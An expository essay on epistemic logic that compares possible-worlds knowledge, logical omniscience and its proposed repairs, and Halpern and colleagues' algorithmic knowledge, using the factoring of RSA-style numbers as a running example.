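# Algorithmic and Resource-Bounded Knowledge in Epistemic Logic, Compared with Cryptographic Knowledge Extractors

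## Knowledge as truth in all possible worlds, and why agents then know too much

Epistemic logic studies statements about knowledge, such as "Alice knows that the door is locked" or "Bob does not know whether Alice knows it". Georg Henrik von Wright proposed a formal treatment of them in the early 1950s, and Jaakko Hintikka wrote the first book on the subject, *Knowledge and Belief*, in 1962. In the 1980s computer scientists took up the logic to reason about networks of machines. Over roughly the same years, cryptographers developed their own definition of knowledge for protocols in which one machine has to convince another that it holds a secret. Even in simple cases, the two definitions differ on whether an agent knows everything that its information implies or only what somebody could feasibly work out.

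A language model's answers reveal only part of what its parameters store, so what it means for a model to know something it has not said is now a practical question. *Inside-Out* (2025) counts a model as having "hidden knowledge" when some function of its internal workings ranks right answers above wrong ones better than every function that sees only what the model expresses outwardly. It reports extreme cases in which a model knew the correct answer perfectly by this measure yet practically never produced it, even over a large number of repeated samples. Formal definitions of knowledge differ on whether the mere existence of an internal function should count as knowing. The oldest of these definitions comes from epistemic logic.

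### Runs, points and local states

An agent with incomplete information cannot tell which of several possible worlds is the actual one, and knows whatever is true in all of them. The standard textbook, *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), illustrates this with someone who walks through San Francisco on a sunny day and has no news from London. It is sunny in San Francisco in every world the walker considers possible, but it is raining in London in only some of them. So the walker knows that it is sunny in San Francisco but does not know whether it is raining in London.

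For systems of machines the worlds have a definite construction. At each moment every agent is in a *local state*, which contains everything the agent has available: the messages it has received, say, and the values of its variables. A *global state* consists of all the local states together with a state of the environment, which covers anything else that matters. A *run* is a function from time (0, 1, 2, and so on) to global states, in other words one complete history. A *system* is a set of runs, namely all the histories that could occur. A *point* (r, m) is a run r together with a time m, and rᵢ(m) is the local state of agent i at that point. Two points are *indistinguishable* to agent i if its local state is the same at both:

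(r, m) ~ᵢ (r′, m′) exactly when rᵢ(m) = r′ᵢ(m′)

An *interpreted system* I is a system plus a table of which basic facts are true at which points. With "⊨" for truth at a point, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), define knowledge by this clause:

(I, r, m) ⊨ Kᵢφ exactly when (I, r′, m′) ⊨ φ for every point (r′, m′) ~ᵢ (r, m)

Under possible-worlds knowledge, or K for short, agent i knows φ if φ is true in every situation compatible with i's local state.

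In a small example of this clause, a sender tosses a coin and sends the result over a line that sometimes loses messages. The system has four runs, since the coin can land heads or tails and the message can be delivered or lost. A local state containing the message "heads" occurs only in runs where the coin landed heads, so a receiver in that state knows the result. A receiver with an empty local state could be in a run with either result, so it does not know the result. The sender's local state is the same whether or not the message arrives, so the sender does not know whether the receiver knows the result.

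The clause does not involve any computation by the agent. Fagin and colleagues call this notion of knowledge external because the designer of a system ascribes it to the components, which need not be able to answer questions about what they "know". Fagin and colleagues ascribe knowledge even to wires and message buffers.

That makes more sense given that K was designed to analyse protocols in distributed systems. The best-known example is coordinated attack, in which two generals must attack together or not at all but can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. Jim Gray formalised the problem in 1978, and according to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) it was the first distributed problem proved unsolvable. Halpern and Moses explained why in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (1990). Under any correct protocol, whenever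 the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Unreliable messengers cannot produce this common knowledge. The argument does not depend on how fast the generals think, which makes the impossibility result stronger. If agents who know everything their information implies cannot coordinate, slower agents cannot either.

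### Logical omniscience

Agents with K are perfect reasoners, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose that agent i knows φ and also knows that φ implies ψ. Then φ and "φ implies ψ" are both true at every point that i cannot distinguish from the actual one. So ψ is true at all those points too, and i knows ψ. In symbols:

(Kᵢφ ∧ Kᵢ(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ Kᵢψ

If φ is true at every point of the system, as every logical truth is, then φ is true at every point that i considers possible. So i knows φ at every point.

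Agents therefore know all logical truths and everything that follows from what they know. Logicians call this *logical omniscience*. For example, an agent who knows the axioms of a theory knows all its theorems, and an agent who knows the rules of chess knows whether White can force a win.

K has other properties that philosophers have disputed. What an agent knows is true (Kᵢφ ⇒ φ), an agent who knows something knows that it knows it, and an agent who does not know something knows that too. Fagin and colleagues trace each of these to a feature of the indistinguishability relation. Truth depends on the relation being reflexive (each point is indistinguishable from itself), knowing that one knows depends on its being transitive, and knowing that one does not know depends on its being symmetric and transitive. A logician can drop one of these properties by choosing a different relation. Omniscience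 remains whichever relation is chosen, because the derivation above used no feature of the relation. As long as the worlds obey logic and knowing means truth in all the worlds an agent considers possible, the agent knows every consequence of what it knows.

Fagin and colleagues acknowledge in the textbook that this definition credits agents with too much knowledge. The book's main example is a puzzle in which children have to work out whether their own foreheads are muddy. With two children, both muddy, each sees only the other's forehead. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either knows if their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Each can now reason that if their own forehead were clean, the other child would have seen no mud and said yes. When the father asks again, both say yes. In the model, each child knows the answer as soon as the other has said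 no. But Fagin and colleagues remark that a child who was not particularly bright might have all this information and still be unable to figure out that he "knew".

Hintikka had already identified the problem in his 1962 book, according to *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026), which still treats how far to idealise the agents in a model as an open question.

### A number and its factors

Suppose a sender secretly picks two primes and publishes their product N, so that the receiver's local state contains N and nothing else of interest. If N = 8051 = 83 × 97, the sender picked 83 and 97 in every run in which the receiver holds 8051, because a whole number has only one prime factorisation. "The smaller prime is 83" is therefore true at every point the receiver considers possible, so the receiver knows it as soon as N arrives.

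Epistemic logic distinguishes knowing that something exists from knowing which thing it is. Someone who hears that a lottery has a winner knows that someone won, K(∃x: x won). Knowing who won is stronger, because there must be a particular person whom the agent knows to have won, ∃x K(x won). The lottery has different winners in different possible worlds, so the weaker statement can hold without the stronger. The prime factors of N, however, are the same in every world in which N is 8051, so an agent who sees the number knows, in the sense of K, which factors it has.

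This causes no problem for 8051, because anyone who divides it by each prime in turn, starting from 2, reaches the factor 83 on the twenty-third attempt. But the argument doesn't depend on size, so it also applies to a number of 2,048 bits, about 617 decimal digits. Numbers of that length protect real messages under RSA, an encryption scheme that an attacker can break by recovering two primes from their product.

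The same absurdity arises with a smaller number, the 260-digit RSA-260. The company RSA Security published it in 1991 in a list of such products, as a challenge. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that the engineer Eric Lu factored it on 3 September 2026, using some 4,900 days of graphics-processor time and a well-established algorithm. Under K, every reader of the 1991 list had known those factors for thirty-five years, and Lu's computation added nothing to anybody's knowledge.

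The record has since risen to 896 bits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of a number of that size. Weis found them on 19 September with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The 2,048-bit challenge number was still unfactored on 1 December 2026, according to the monitoring page *Is RSA broken?* (2026).

Halpern and colleagues call K *implicit* knowledge, which covers what follows from an agent's information. *Explicit* knowledge is what the agent can produce or act on. In their example, two agents receive an encrypted message, but only one has the secret key. That agent can decrypt the message and knows its content explicitly. The other knows the content implicitly, since the encrypted text determines it, though this is probably of no practical use to him.

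The gap also appears when no hard mathematics is involved. Designers of network protocols often say that once machine A knows that B has received a message, A will stop sending it. Suppose A gets a message from a third machine, C, that C could not have sent unless B had received the original. Then A knows, in the sense of K, that the original arrived. In practice A keeps sending until B's acknowledgement comes in, because A's program checks only for that. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the designers did not mean "knows" in the sense of K.

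The mismatch is serious for security work. Halpern and Pucella point out in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that anyone reasoning about adversaries who cannot factor a large number is reasoning about agents who are not logically omniscient. K is no better suited to the question about neural networks. Under K, a message buffer that holds a 2,048-bit product knows the product's factors, and so does any network, trained or untrained, that has the number in its input.

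### Feasible computation and witnesses

To say what is wrong with crediting the buffer with the factors, one needs a measure of what an agent could work out. Complexity theory has a standard one. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of its steps is at most some fixed power of the length of its input, and cryptographers treat this as their stand-in for "feasible". Multiplying two n-bit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, which is polynomial. Searching for a factor of an n-bit number by trying every candidate up to its square root takes about 2^(n/2) divisions, which is not. For 8051, with 13 bits, that is about ninety. For 2,048 bits it is about 2^1024. Better algorithms than this exist, but nobody has published one that runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. (A large enough quantum computer would change that.)

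Halpern and colleagues explain that time in complexity theory counts these steps, which are machine instructions, whereas time in a run divides a system's behaviour into convenient rounds. K does not take the instructions into account.

*Probabilistic* polynomial time lets the algorithm toss coins, so we also need to define what chance of success is too small to matter. A probability is *negligible* if, as the input length n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every power of n. The chance of finding a prime factor by guessing n/2 random bits is negligible, since at most two of the 2^(n/2) possible strings are right. This definition is convenient because a polynomial number of attempts, each with a negligible chance, still has a negligible chance of succeeding.

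Infeasibility in this sense applies to families of numbers, not single ones, because for any particular N a very short program can factor it at once by printing its two prime factors. The usual assumption is therefore that no single probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm factors randomly chosen products of two large primes with more than negligible probability. Nobody has proved this.

*Quantifying Knowledge Complexity* (Goldreich and Petrank, 1997) distinguishes information from computing ability by imagining that Alice, whose computing power is unlimited, sends messages to Bob, who is limited to probabilistic polynomial time. If Alice sends Bob n random bits, he receives n bits of information but gains no computing ability, because he could have tossed the coins himself. If she sends him the prime factors of a number they both already have, he receives no information, because the number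 determines its factors. But he can now do many things he could not do before, such as extracting square roots modulo that number. Under K, Bob gains knowledge from the random bits, which rule out possible worlds, but not from the factors, which rule out none. Goldreich and Petrank do not count anything Bob could have obtained without the interaction as knowledge, so for them the factors are knowledge and the random bits are not.

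The factors Alice sends are an example of a *witness*. A *witness relation* R is a set of pairs (x, w), where x is a statement and the witness w is a string that proves it. A polynomial-time algorithm can check whether a given pair belongs to R, and w may be at most polynomially longer than x. For factoring, x is the number and w is a pair of whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is x. So (8051, (83, 97)) belongs to the relation, and checking it takes one multiplication. Such relations are useful in cryptography because finding w from x alone may be infeasible even though checking it is easy. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* (2026) makes the same observation about RSA-260, whose published factor anyone can confirm with a single division. Having a witness also differs from knowing that one exists, since fast tests can show that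 a large number is composite without finding any of its factors.

There are two main ways to repair the definition of knowledge. Logicians changed the logic so that an agent must compute what it knows. In the version of Halpern and colleagues, the agent's local state includes an algorithm, and the agent knows a statement if that algorithm outputs "Yes" when run on the agent's data. Cryptographers defined a machine as knowing a witness if an efficient procedure with access to the machine, called an *extractor*, can obtain the witness from it. Because the extractor works from outside the machine, the machine can qualify as knowing a secret that it never states.

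## Logics that limit what an agent knows without modelling computation

Logicians were trying to avoid logical omniscience well before Halpern and colleagues put an algorithm into the agent's local state in 1994. The earlier approaches change the truth clause for knowledge so that an agent can miss some consequences of its information, but they don't describe how the agent arrives at the consequences it does know.

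To compare these repairs, Halpern and Pucella use one agent, a set W of worlds, and a subset W′ of worlds that the agent considers possible. Kφ holds when φ is true at every world in W′. The receiver who holds the number 8051 can serve as a test case. Let p be the sentence "the smaller prime factor of 8051 is 83". Kp holds even if the receiver has not tried to factor the number. A good repair should make p unknown in that case and, ideally, explain why.

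### Lists, awareness and impossible worlds

The simplest repair is to write down what the agent knows, as Eberle did in 1974 and Konolige in 1986. In this *syntactic* approach, each world w comes with a set of sentences C(w), and the clause is:

the agent knows φ at w exactly when φ ∈ C(w)

If the modeller leaves p out of the set, the receiver does not know p. But the modeller has to decide what the agent knows before writing the model. Halpern and Pucella remark that the approach therefore does not help anyone discover properties of knowledge in a given situation.

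Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, kept the possible worlds and added a condition. Their idea was that someone has to be aware of a concept before having beliefs about it. If A(w) is the set of sentences that the agent is aware of at w, the clause becomes:

the agent explicitly knows φ at w exactly when Kφ holds and φ ∈ A(w)

The receiver now knows p implicitly, and lacks explicit knowledge of it if p is outside A(w). But it is hard to see why p should be outside. The receiver has heard of 83, of 8051 and of prime numbers, so in the ordinary sense of the word he is aware of p. To get the right answer the modeller has to read "aware of p" as something like "has worked out whether p", which is a statement about computation. (Algorithmic knowledge, with a sound algorithm, is a special kind of awareness in which a program determines the set.)

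The third repair changes the worlds. Hintikka (1989), in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, a paper that first appeared in 1975, granted that the assumption of omniscience is obviously mistaken. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, restates Hintikka's version of the problem as four claims that cannot all be true:

1. An agent knows whatever is true at every world that is possible for all the agent knows.
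2. Some agents know a sentence without knowing all its consequences.
3. Logical truths are the sentences true at every possible world.
4. Every world that is possible for all an agent knows is logically possible.

Hintikka rejected the fourth because people who have not worked out the consequences of what they know may have to take seriously options that contain hidden contradictions.

Formally, W′ may include *impossible worlds* from outside W, where an arbitrary list of sentences determines what is true. The clause for knowledge stays the same, except that φ must now also be true at the impossible worlds in W′. For the receiver, we can use 24 worlds, one for each prime below 90, since the smaller factor of 8051 cannot be larger than that. The smaller factor is 83 in one world and 7 in another. Every world except the one with 83 is impossible, but the receiver has not checked, so he does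 not know p, although he does know that 8051 has two prime factors. This is more natural than the awareness model, in which he has ruled out every alternative to 83 and still does not know that the factor is 83.

Hintikka wanted only worlds whose inconsistency is too subtle to notice, and he used Veikko Rantala's *urn models* to describe them. To evaluate a sentence with quantifiers ("for every x there is a y such that..."), one draws an individual from an urn for each quantifier. In an urn model, unlike an ordinary model, the contents of the urn can change between draws. In one of Jago's examples, the individuals a and b are both available on the first two draws but only a is available on the third. A sentence with at most two nested quantifiers has the same truth value here as in the corresponding ordinary model, so only someone who considers three draws in a row could notice anything wrong.

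This gives a principled measure of how far an agent has looked, but it does not capture the receiver's limits. "83 × 97 = 8051" contains no quantifiers, so it needs no draws. As long as the worlds keep ordinary multiplication, the sentence is true in every urn model, and the receiver counts as knowing it.

### When the approaches are equivalent

Halpern and Pucella review a theorem showing that all these approaches and algorithmic knowledge are equally expressive. For any finite set F of sentences and any consistent description of the actual world, each approach has a model in which that description is true and the agent knows exactly the sentences in F.

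The proof constructs each model so that the agent knows exactly the sentences in F. In the syntactic model, C(w) is F. In the algorithmic model, the program answers "Yes" to exactly the members of F. In the impossible-worlds model, the agent considers a single world, an impossible one where exactly the sentences in F are true. In the awareness model, W′ is empty. Kφ then holds for every φ, because there is no world in W′ where φ is false. The awareness set alone therefore determines what the agent knows, and the modeller sets it equal to F.

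Since F can be any finite set, even the empty one, no general law about knowledge holds. For example, an agent can know "φ and ψ" without knowing φ. Halpern and Pucella prove that the only formulas valid in these models are those that hold by propositional logic alone, with "the agent knows φ" treated as an unanalysed sentence.

An agent that considers no world possible is strange, but the equivalence breaks down if W′ must contain at least one genuine world. In both awareness models and impossible-worlds models, everything the agent knows must then be true at that world, so the agent can no longer know both φ and its negation. The two approaches also stop being equivalent to each other. In an awareness model, an agent can know that it knows φ without knowing φ, because the awareness set can differ from world to world. This cannot happen in an impossible-worlds model with a genuine world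 in W′. If the agent considers every genuine world possible, the two approaches become equivalent again, and the only law left in both is that whatever the agent knows is true. These restrictions do not affect the syntactic and algorithmic approaches, whose clauses do not mention W′.

Adding probability makes the difference much larger. The trick with the empty set no longer works, because at least one world must carry the probability. In the awareness model, the receiver assigns probability 1 to p, the claim that the smaller factor is 83, because p is true at every world in W′. In the impossible-worlds model, the receiver can spread probability evenly over the 24 worlds, which gives p probability 1/24.

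Halpern and Pucella prove the general version. In awareness models all the usual laws of probability hold, so logically equivalent sentences are equally probable, and the probabilities of φ and its negation add up to 1. In impossible-worlds models these two probabilities can add up to more or less than 1, because an impossible world can make both sentences true or neither. Every probability still lies between 0 and 1, but few of the other usual laws hold. Halpern and Pucella accept awareness models if the probabilities are objective. If the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of confidence, the awareness approach limits what the agent knows but still has the agent reason perfectly about probabilities.

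### Where the ignorance comes from

Where the approaches are equally expressive, Halpern and Pucella regard the choice among them as pragmatic and say it should depend on why the agent falls short of omniscience. Awareness is the natural model for an agent who lacks a concept, and economists have mostly used it this way. Algorithmic knowledge fits an agent who lacks computing power and whose algorithm the modeller knows. Sometimes the algorithm doesn't matter. In one of their examples, Alice wonders whether the eavesdropper Eve has decrypted a message, and has no idea what program Eve is running. Alice can use an awareness model in which Eve is aware of the message at some worlds and not at others, and assign a probability to each group of worlds. Impossible worlds suit an agent who has an imperfect picture of the situation, such as someone who does not know whether a large number is prime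 and considers either answer possible.

The three repairs of the logic share a weakness. By the theorem on expressiveness, they can describe any pattern of ignorance. A modeller can write down an agent who knows the factors of RSA-260 but not those of 15, or one who knows that 83 × 97 = 8051 but not that 97 × 83 = 8051, as easily as the ordinary receiver. So the models do not explain why the receiver knows that 8051 is odd but does not know that 83 divides it. Halpern and Pucella acknowledge that anyone who uses one of these models has to say where the list, the awareness set or the impossible worlds came from. They ask the same about the algorithm in algorithmic knowledge, although an algorithm at least produces its answers by steps that one can inspect.

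Defenders reply by explaining where the sets come from. Konolige's list contains whatever follows from an initial set of sentences by fixed rules of inference, which are sound but may be incomplete. A receiver with a rule for recognising odd numbers but no rule for division would then have the right pattern of knowledge. Halpern and Pucella note that this makes syntactic knowledge an instance of algorithmic knowledge. Song (2022) similarly computes awareness from the agent's belief base, the sentences the agent starts with. This is an improvement, though it leaves open how sentences get into the base.

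Halpern and Pucella propose a recipe for impossible worlds. The modeller describes a large set of worlds without working out the details of each, and adds a quick test that throws out those the agent can see to be impossible. The receiver starts with 24 worlds. The last digit of 8051 rules out 2 and 5 as factors, and the sum of its digits, 14, rules out 3, which leaves 21 worlds. Each further division that fails removes another world, and after 79 has failed only 83 and 89 remain. This explains why the receiver knows one thing and not another, but only through the test, which is itself a computation.

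Restricting the impossible worlds by a logical rule instead is difficult. Bjerring points out in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* that worlds where "anything goes" make it easy to model agents who cannot manage even the most elementary deductions. Modelling agents who are competent but limited is much harder, and Bjerring presents an impossibility result about it. For example, we could require every world in W′ to respect a single easy step: if φ and "φ implies ψ" are true there, so is ψ. But a conclusion a thousand such steps from what the agent knows is then also true at all those worlds, so the agent knows it too, and the rule does not limit how many steps the agent takes.

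### Hyperintensional logics

Philosophers call a notion *hyperintensional* if it can apply to one sentence and not to another that is true in exactly the same worlds. Each of the three repairs makes knowledge hyperintensional, which possible-worlds knowledge is not. Recent work has looked for a principled way to decide which equivalent sentences a logic should separate, and one popular answer is to separate those that differ in topic.

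Kubyshkina and Petrolo apply this answer to ignorance in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, with an example adapted from Robert Stalnaker. William III of England was not ignorant of whether England could avoid a war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. Let a be "England can avoid war with France" and b be "England can avoid nuclear war with France". Then a is logically equivalent to "a, and either b or not b", but William was ignorant only of the longer sentence.

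In their logic, every basic sentence has a topic, and the topic of a complex sentence combines the topics of its parts. The agent is ignorant whether φ if the topic of φ goes beyond the topics the agent grasps, or if φ is true at some of the worlds the agent considers and false at others. This explains where the ignorance comes from better than a bare awareness set does, since it ties ignorance to what the agent is able to think about.

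It does not help with the receiver, however. He grasps the topic of p, and p is true at every world he considers, so he is not ignorant whether p. The same holds for a 2,048-bit number. Kubyshkina and Petrolo say that William may well be able to tell that "b or not b" is true when someone shows it to him, and that his trouble is that he is in no position to begin the inquiry. Someone with a 2,048-bit product can begin at once but cannot feasibly finish. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) extends hyperintensional logic from knowledge to intention, but distinctions of topic do not measure how much computation it takes to reason within a topic.

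### Omniscience as an idealisation

Another response is to leave K as it is and defend omniscience as an idealisation, as Hintikka did in his 1962 book. On his account, it is "indefensible" for someone to keep denying that he knows a conclusion after seeing it derived from things he knows, by an argument he would accept. Jago argues that this fails as an account of K. Some sentences are too long for anyone to read, and some logicians reject forms of argument that the logic assumes, so K credits agents with knowing conclusions that no argument would make them accept. If we drop the reference to what the agent would accept, "indefensible" just means that the conclusion follows from the premises, which is no reason to say that the agent knows it.

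Stalnaker accepts omniscience because he thinks that beliefs are states that guide action, rather than sentences stored in the head, and that their content is a set of possible worlds. Two sentences true in the same worlds therefore express the same belief, so nobody can hold one without the other. On this view, apparent ignorance of a necessary truth must be something else. *In Defence of Logical Omniscience*, a thesis from the University of Tartu, sets out and defends his two-part account of what it is.

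The first part is *metalinguistic*: what people learn from a deduction is a fact about language. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, gives the example of someone who walks around in a T-shirt and says that he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He knows that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, and what he lacks is knowledge of the Fahrenheit scale. Similarly, the receiver might not know that "83 × 97" and "8051" name the same number. But the receiver does know the rules of decimal notation and multiplication, and it follows from those rules what "83 × 97" names. An omniscient agent who knew the rules would know that as well. (Zeynep Soysal's 2022 approach combines the metalinguistic answer with a computational one.)

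In the second part of Stalnaker's account, a person's information can be divided among separate dispositions to act, and deduction integrates them. Fagin and Halpern's 1985 paper contains a logic along these lines, in which an agent is a society of minds, each with its own cluster of beliefs. Such an agent can believe φ in one cluster and "φ implies ψ" in another without ever concluding ψ.

Yap, in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, compares epistemic logic to idealised models in science, which describe a system while leaving something out, as a model of a falling stone might ignore friction. Yap rejects the normative reading, in which K describes how people ought to reason. That reading is implausible for RSA-260, since nobody who read the challenge list in 1991 was at fault for not knowing the factors. Omniscience leaves out the work of getting at information that the agent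 already has. This does no harm in the coordinated attack problem, but the security of a cipher depends on how much work that takes.

Schwarz also treats the problem as one of access to information. He describes making a chess move that allows checkmate in two. An opponent could explain the mate step by step, and no step would be news to him. He thinks impossible worlds misdescribe this case, because it is unclear what impossible situation he had in mind, and it was surely not one in which the bishop could not move. He finds dividing the agent's information into fragments more promising but too crude, since people can often combine two or three facts and act on the result while failing to combine seven or eight.

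Factoring is an even harder case for that approach. Someone with a 2,048-bit product can test any single candidate factor by combining the number with the rules of division, but there are too many candidates to test. It is hard to see how splitting his information into fragments could represent that. Schwarz would like a model that drops the assumption of instant access without depending on the details of an agent's cognitive architecture, but he is not sure that such a model exists.

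## Algorithmic knowledge: an agent knows what its own algorithm can answer

Halpern and colleagues include in their model the program each agent uses to work out what it knows, the kind of detail about an agent's make-up that Schwarz hoped to leave out. They include it because an agent that has to act on its knowledge must first compute that knowledge.

### What it takes to have an algorithm

Suppose we want an algorithm that takes an agent's local state and a sentence φ, and returns "Yes" if the agent knows φ and "No" if he does not. A "No" leaves open whether φ is true. In the coin example, a receiver whose message got lost should get "No" for both "the coin landed heads" and "the coin landed tails". Halpern and colleagues add a third answer, "?", for cases where the algorithm cannot work out whether the agent knows φ. Without it, the algorithm would have to settle every question about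 the agent's knowledge at every point, and the purpose was to model agents who can't do that.

It is harder to say when an agent *has* such an algorithm. Being able to compute whether he knows φ must require more than that some algorithm he can run gives the right answer, because that condition is always met. Suppose a receiver holds a 2,048-bit product of two primes, and let φ be "the smaller prime factor ends in the digit 3". If φ is true, he knows it in the sense of K and the right answer is "Yes". If φ is false, the right answer is "No". The receiver can run a program that always prints "Yes" and another that always prints "No", and one of them is right. If that were enough, he could compute whether he knows φ, and likewise for every other sentence, so explicit knowledge would again coincide with K.

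The receiver, of course, has no idea which of the two programs to trust. Halpern and colleagues conclude that having an algorithm includes knowing when to use it. They build this into the model by making the algorithm part of the local state, which becomes a pair (A, ℓ). A is the agent's *local algorithm* and ℓ, his *local data*, is everything else in the state. If agent i is in state (A, ℓ) at the point (r, m), then:

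(I, r, m) ⊨ Xᵢφ exactly when A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes"

Xᵢφ means that agent i has *algorithmic knowledge* of φ. The agent lacks this knowledge if its algorithm answers "No" or "?". The algorithm must always halt, and it may differ from one point to another because new information can lead an agent to switch methods or devise a new one.

The receiver's state contains one program, and X depends on what that program outputs when run on his data, so it no longer matters that some other program would have given the right answer.

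The algorithm is part of the agent's local state, so it helps determine which points the agent can tell apart. Suppose someone who saw the coin land gives the receiver a program that answers "Yes" to "the coin landed heads", and gives him this program only in runs where the coin did land heads. Then the coin landed heads at every point where the receiver is in that state, so he knows the result in the sense of K, just as he would if he had been sent a message. A constant answer can therefore express real knowledge, provided that the agent would have had a different program if the facts had been different.

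The model does not specify how the agent got his algorithm, so a modeller can still describe a reader of the 1991 challenge list whose algorithm contains the factors of RSA-260. In other cases it is unclear which algorithm to assign. Halpern and Pucella imagine Alice, who does not know whether a certain number is prime. She could find out with enough time, but she is not following any procedure that is easy to describe. To give her algorithmic knowledge, we have to pick a procedure for her, and "Alice knows that the number is prime" then means that she knows it as tested by that procedure.

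### Sound and complete algorithms

So far nothing prevents an agent's algorithm from answering "Yes" to a falsehood. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm A *sound* for agent i in a given system if two conditions hold for every sentence φ, at every point where i uses A:

- if A answers "Yes" to φ, then Kᵢφ is true;
- if A answers "No" to φ, then Kᵢφ is false.

At points where the agent uses a sound algorithm, Xᵢφ implies Kᵢφ, and therefore φ, since whatever an agent knows in the sense of K is true. Even an algorithm that always answers "?" is sound, because it never answers "Yes" or "No". An algorithm that always answers "No" is unsound, because agents know every logical truth in the sense of K and the algorithm is wrong about those.

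An algorithm is *complete* if it never answers "?". With a sound and complete algorithm, X and K coincide. We have already shown that Xᵢφ implies Kᵢφ. Conversely, if Kᵢφ is true, soundness rules out "No" and completeness rules out "?", so the algorithm answers "Yes".

Logical omniscience then returns in full, since X now has all the properties of K. For the receiver with the 2,048-bit product, we could use such an algorithm to find the smaller prime factor by binary search. We would ask whether the number has a prime factor below 2^1023, then below half or one and a half times that, and so on, halving the range each time until we had the factor after about a thousand questions. If the algorithm ran in polynomial time, we could factor in polynomial time, so no such polynomial-time algorithm exists under the usual assumption that factoring is hard.

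Halpern and colleagues therefore regard completeness as too strong a requirement for most applications, and restrict it. An algorithm is complete with respect to a set of sentences and a set of possible local data if it gives a definite answer to each sentence on each of the data. They intended this restriction for programs that test what an agent knows. A machine cannot directly run an instruction such as "if you know that B has the message, stop sending", because K does not come with a way of computing it. Replacing K by X gives an *algorithmic program*, which a machine can run. The program contains finitely many tests for knowledge, so the local algorithm needs to answer only those, and only in the states where the program reaches them.

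One of their examples is a database that is sound and fast but incomplete. Suppose it has been told facts in propositional logic, which together form the formula κ. Ideally it would answer "Yes" to φ whenever κ implies φ, but no polynomial-time method is known for checking this in general. In 1984, Hector Levesque defined a stricter relation that holds only when κ implies φ, and that a program can check in polynomial time for formulas in conjunctive normal form (an "and" of "or"s). If the database answers "Yes" when Levesque's relation holds and "?" otherwise, its "Yes" answers are always correct, but it misses some consequences of κ.

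Halpern and colleagues link soundness to an agent's rationality, because a rational agent does not want to act on false information, and completeness to expertise, because an expert answers "?" less often.

### One question for several agents

For example, suppose the sender picks any two primes of at most three digits and publishes their product N. The receiver might hold 8051, which is 83 × 97, or 10403, which is 101 × 103. The question is whether N has a prime factor below 90. The number 8051 does, so everyone who receives it knows this in the sense of K.

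The first agent's data consist of N, and his algorithm uses trial division by each of the 24 primes below 90. For 8051, the first 22 divisions fail, division by 83 succeeds, and the algorithm answers "Yes". For 10403, all 24 divisions fail and it answers "No". This is correct because 10403 has no prime factor below 90, so the agent cannot know that it has one. If the algorithm answers "?" to all other questions, it is sound, and it is complete with respect to this question.

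Another agent might stop sooner, after the tenth prime, 29. His algorithm then has to answer "?" for 8051. Under the definition, "No" would be a false statement about K, even though "No, I don't know" would be honest in ordinary speech.

The next agent has both 8051 and 83 as data. His algorithm divides 8051 by 83 and answers "Yes" if there is no remainder and the divisor lies between 2 and 89. Otherwise it answers "?". It doesn't need to check that 83 is prime, because any divisor in that range has a prime factor no larger than itself. This agent has algorithmic knowledge after a single division. In the sense of K, he learned nothing about the factors of 8051 from the extra data, but it saved him 22 divisions.

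The last agent's algorithm always answers "Yes". For 8051 he has algorithmic knowledge that N has a prime factor below 90, as the others do, because the clause for X depends only on the answer at this one point. Unlike the others' algorithms, his is not sound, because soundness depends on the answers at all the points where he uses the algorithm, and his "Yes" for 10403 is wrong. He also has algorithmic knowledge that 8051 is even and that it is odd, since the algorithm answers "Yes" to both.

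An agent who has been told that N is a product of two primes can also answer the question without dividing anything. The smaller prime cannot exceed the square root of N, and 90² is 8100, so the agent can answer "Yes" for every N below 8100. For 8051, he knows that there is a factor below 90 but may not know which. If we ask whether 83 divides N, this agent's algorithm answers "?", while the trial divider can answer "Yes". X applies to particular sentences, so whether an agent who answers "Yes" could also produce a witness depends on which sentence we asked about.

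### Data or algorithm

In Halpern and colleagues' account, the data in an agent's local state hold factual knowledge about the world ("knowing that"), and the algorithm holds operational knowledge ("knowing how"). They illustrate this with blackjack. A naive player's data usually contain only his own hand and the cards exposed on the table, and his algorithm is a simple rule for when to draw another card. A card counter also remembers the cards from earlier rounds and uses a better algorithm. The odds are against the naive player, but the extra data and better algorithm put them in favour of a good enough counter.

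Suppose that all four aces have come up in earlier rounds of a game with a single pack. A player who has forgotten those rounds does not know, even in the sense of K, that the next card can't be an ace. A player who remembers the four aces but never thinks to use that fact does know it in the sense of K, and lacks only algorithmic knowledge. Telling the first player about the aces would help him, but the second already has that information and needs a better method.

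The division is not always obvious, as Halpern and colleagues point out with the example of a secret decryption key. We can treat the key as data that the agent feeds to a general decryption program, or we can build it into the program, which then needs only the encrypted message. The agent gets the same answers either way, so X does not change, but in the first case we say that he knows a fact, which number the key is, and in the second that he knows how to read the messages. Completeness also changes, because the program with the key inside gives a definite answer on every message encrypted for that agent, whereas the general program does so only on data that contain the key. The 83 in the example above could likewise have been part of the program.

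An agent's local data can also record the progress of a computation. Halpern and colleagues require the local algorithm to finish within one round of the run, so the modeller has to spread a longer computation over successive states. In trial division, for example, the receiver tests one prime in each round and records the result, and his local algorithm only looks up the record. For 8051 it answers "?" for 22 rounds and "Yes" from the twenty-third, so his algorithmic knowledge grows while his knowledge in the sense of K stays the same. Halpern and colleagues show that *step-logics*, which model an agent who draws one inference at each moment, are a special case of this arrangement.

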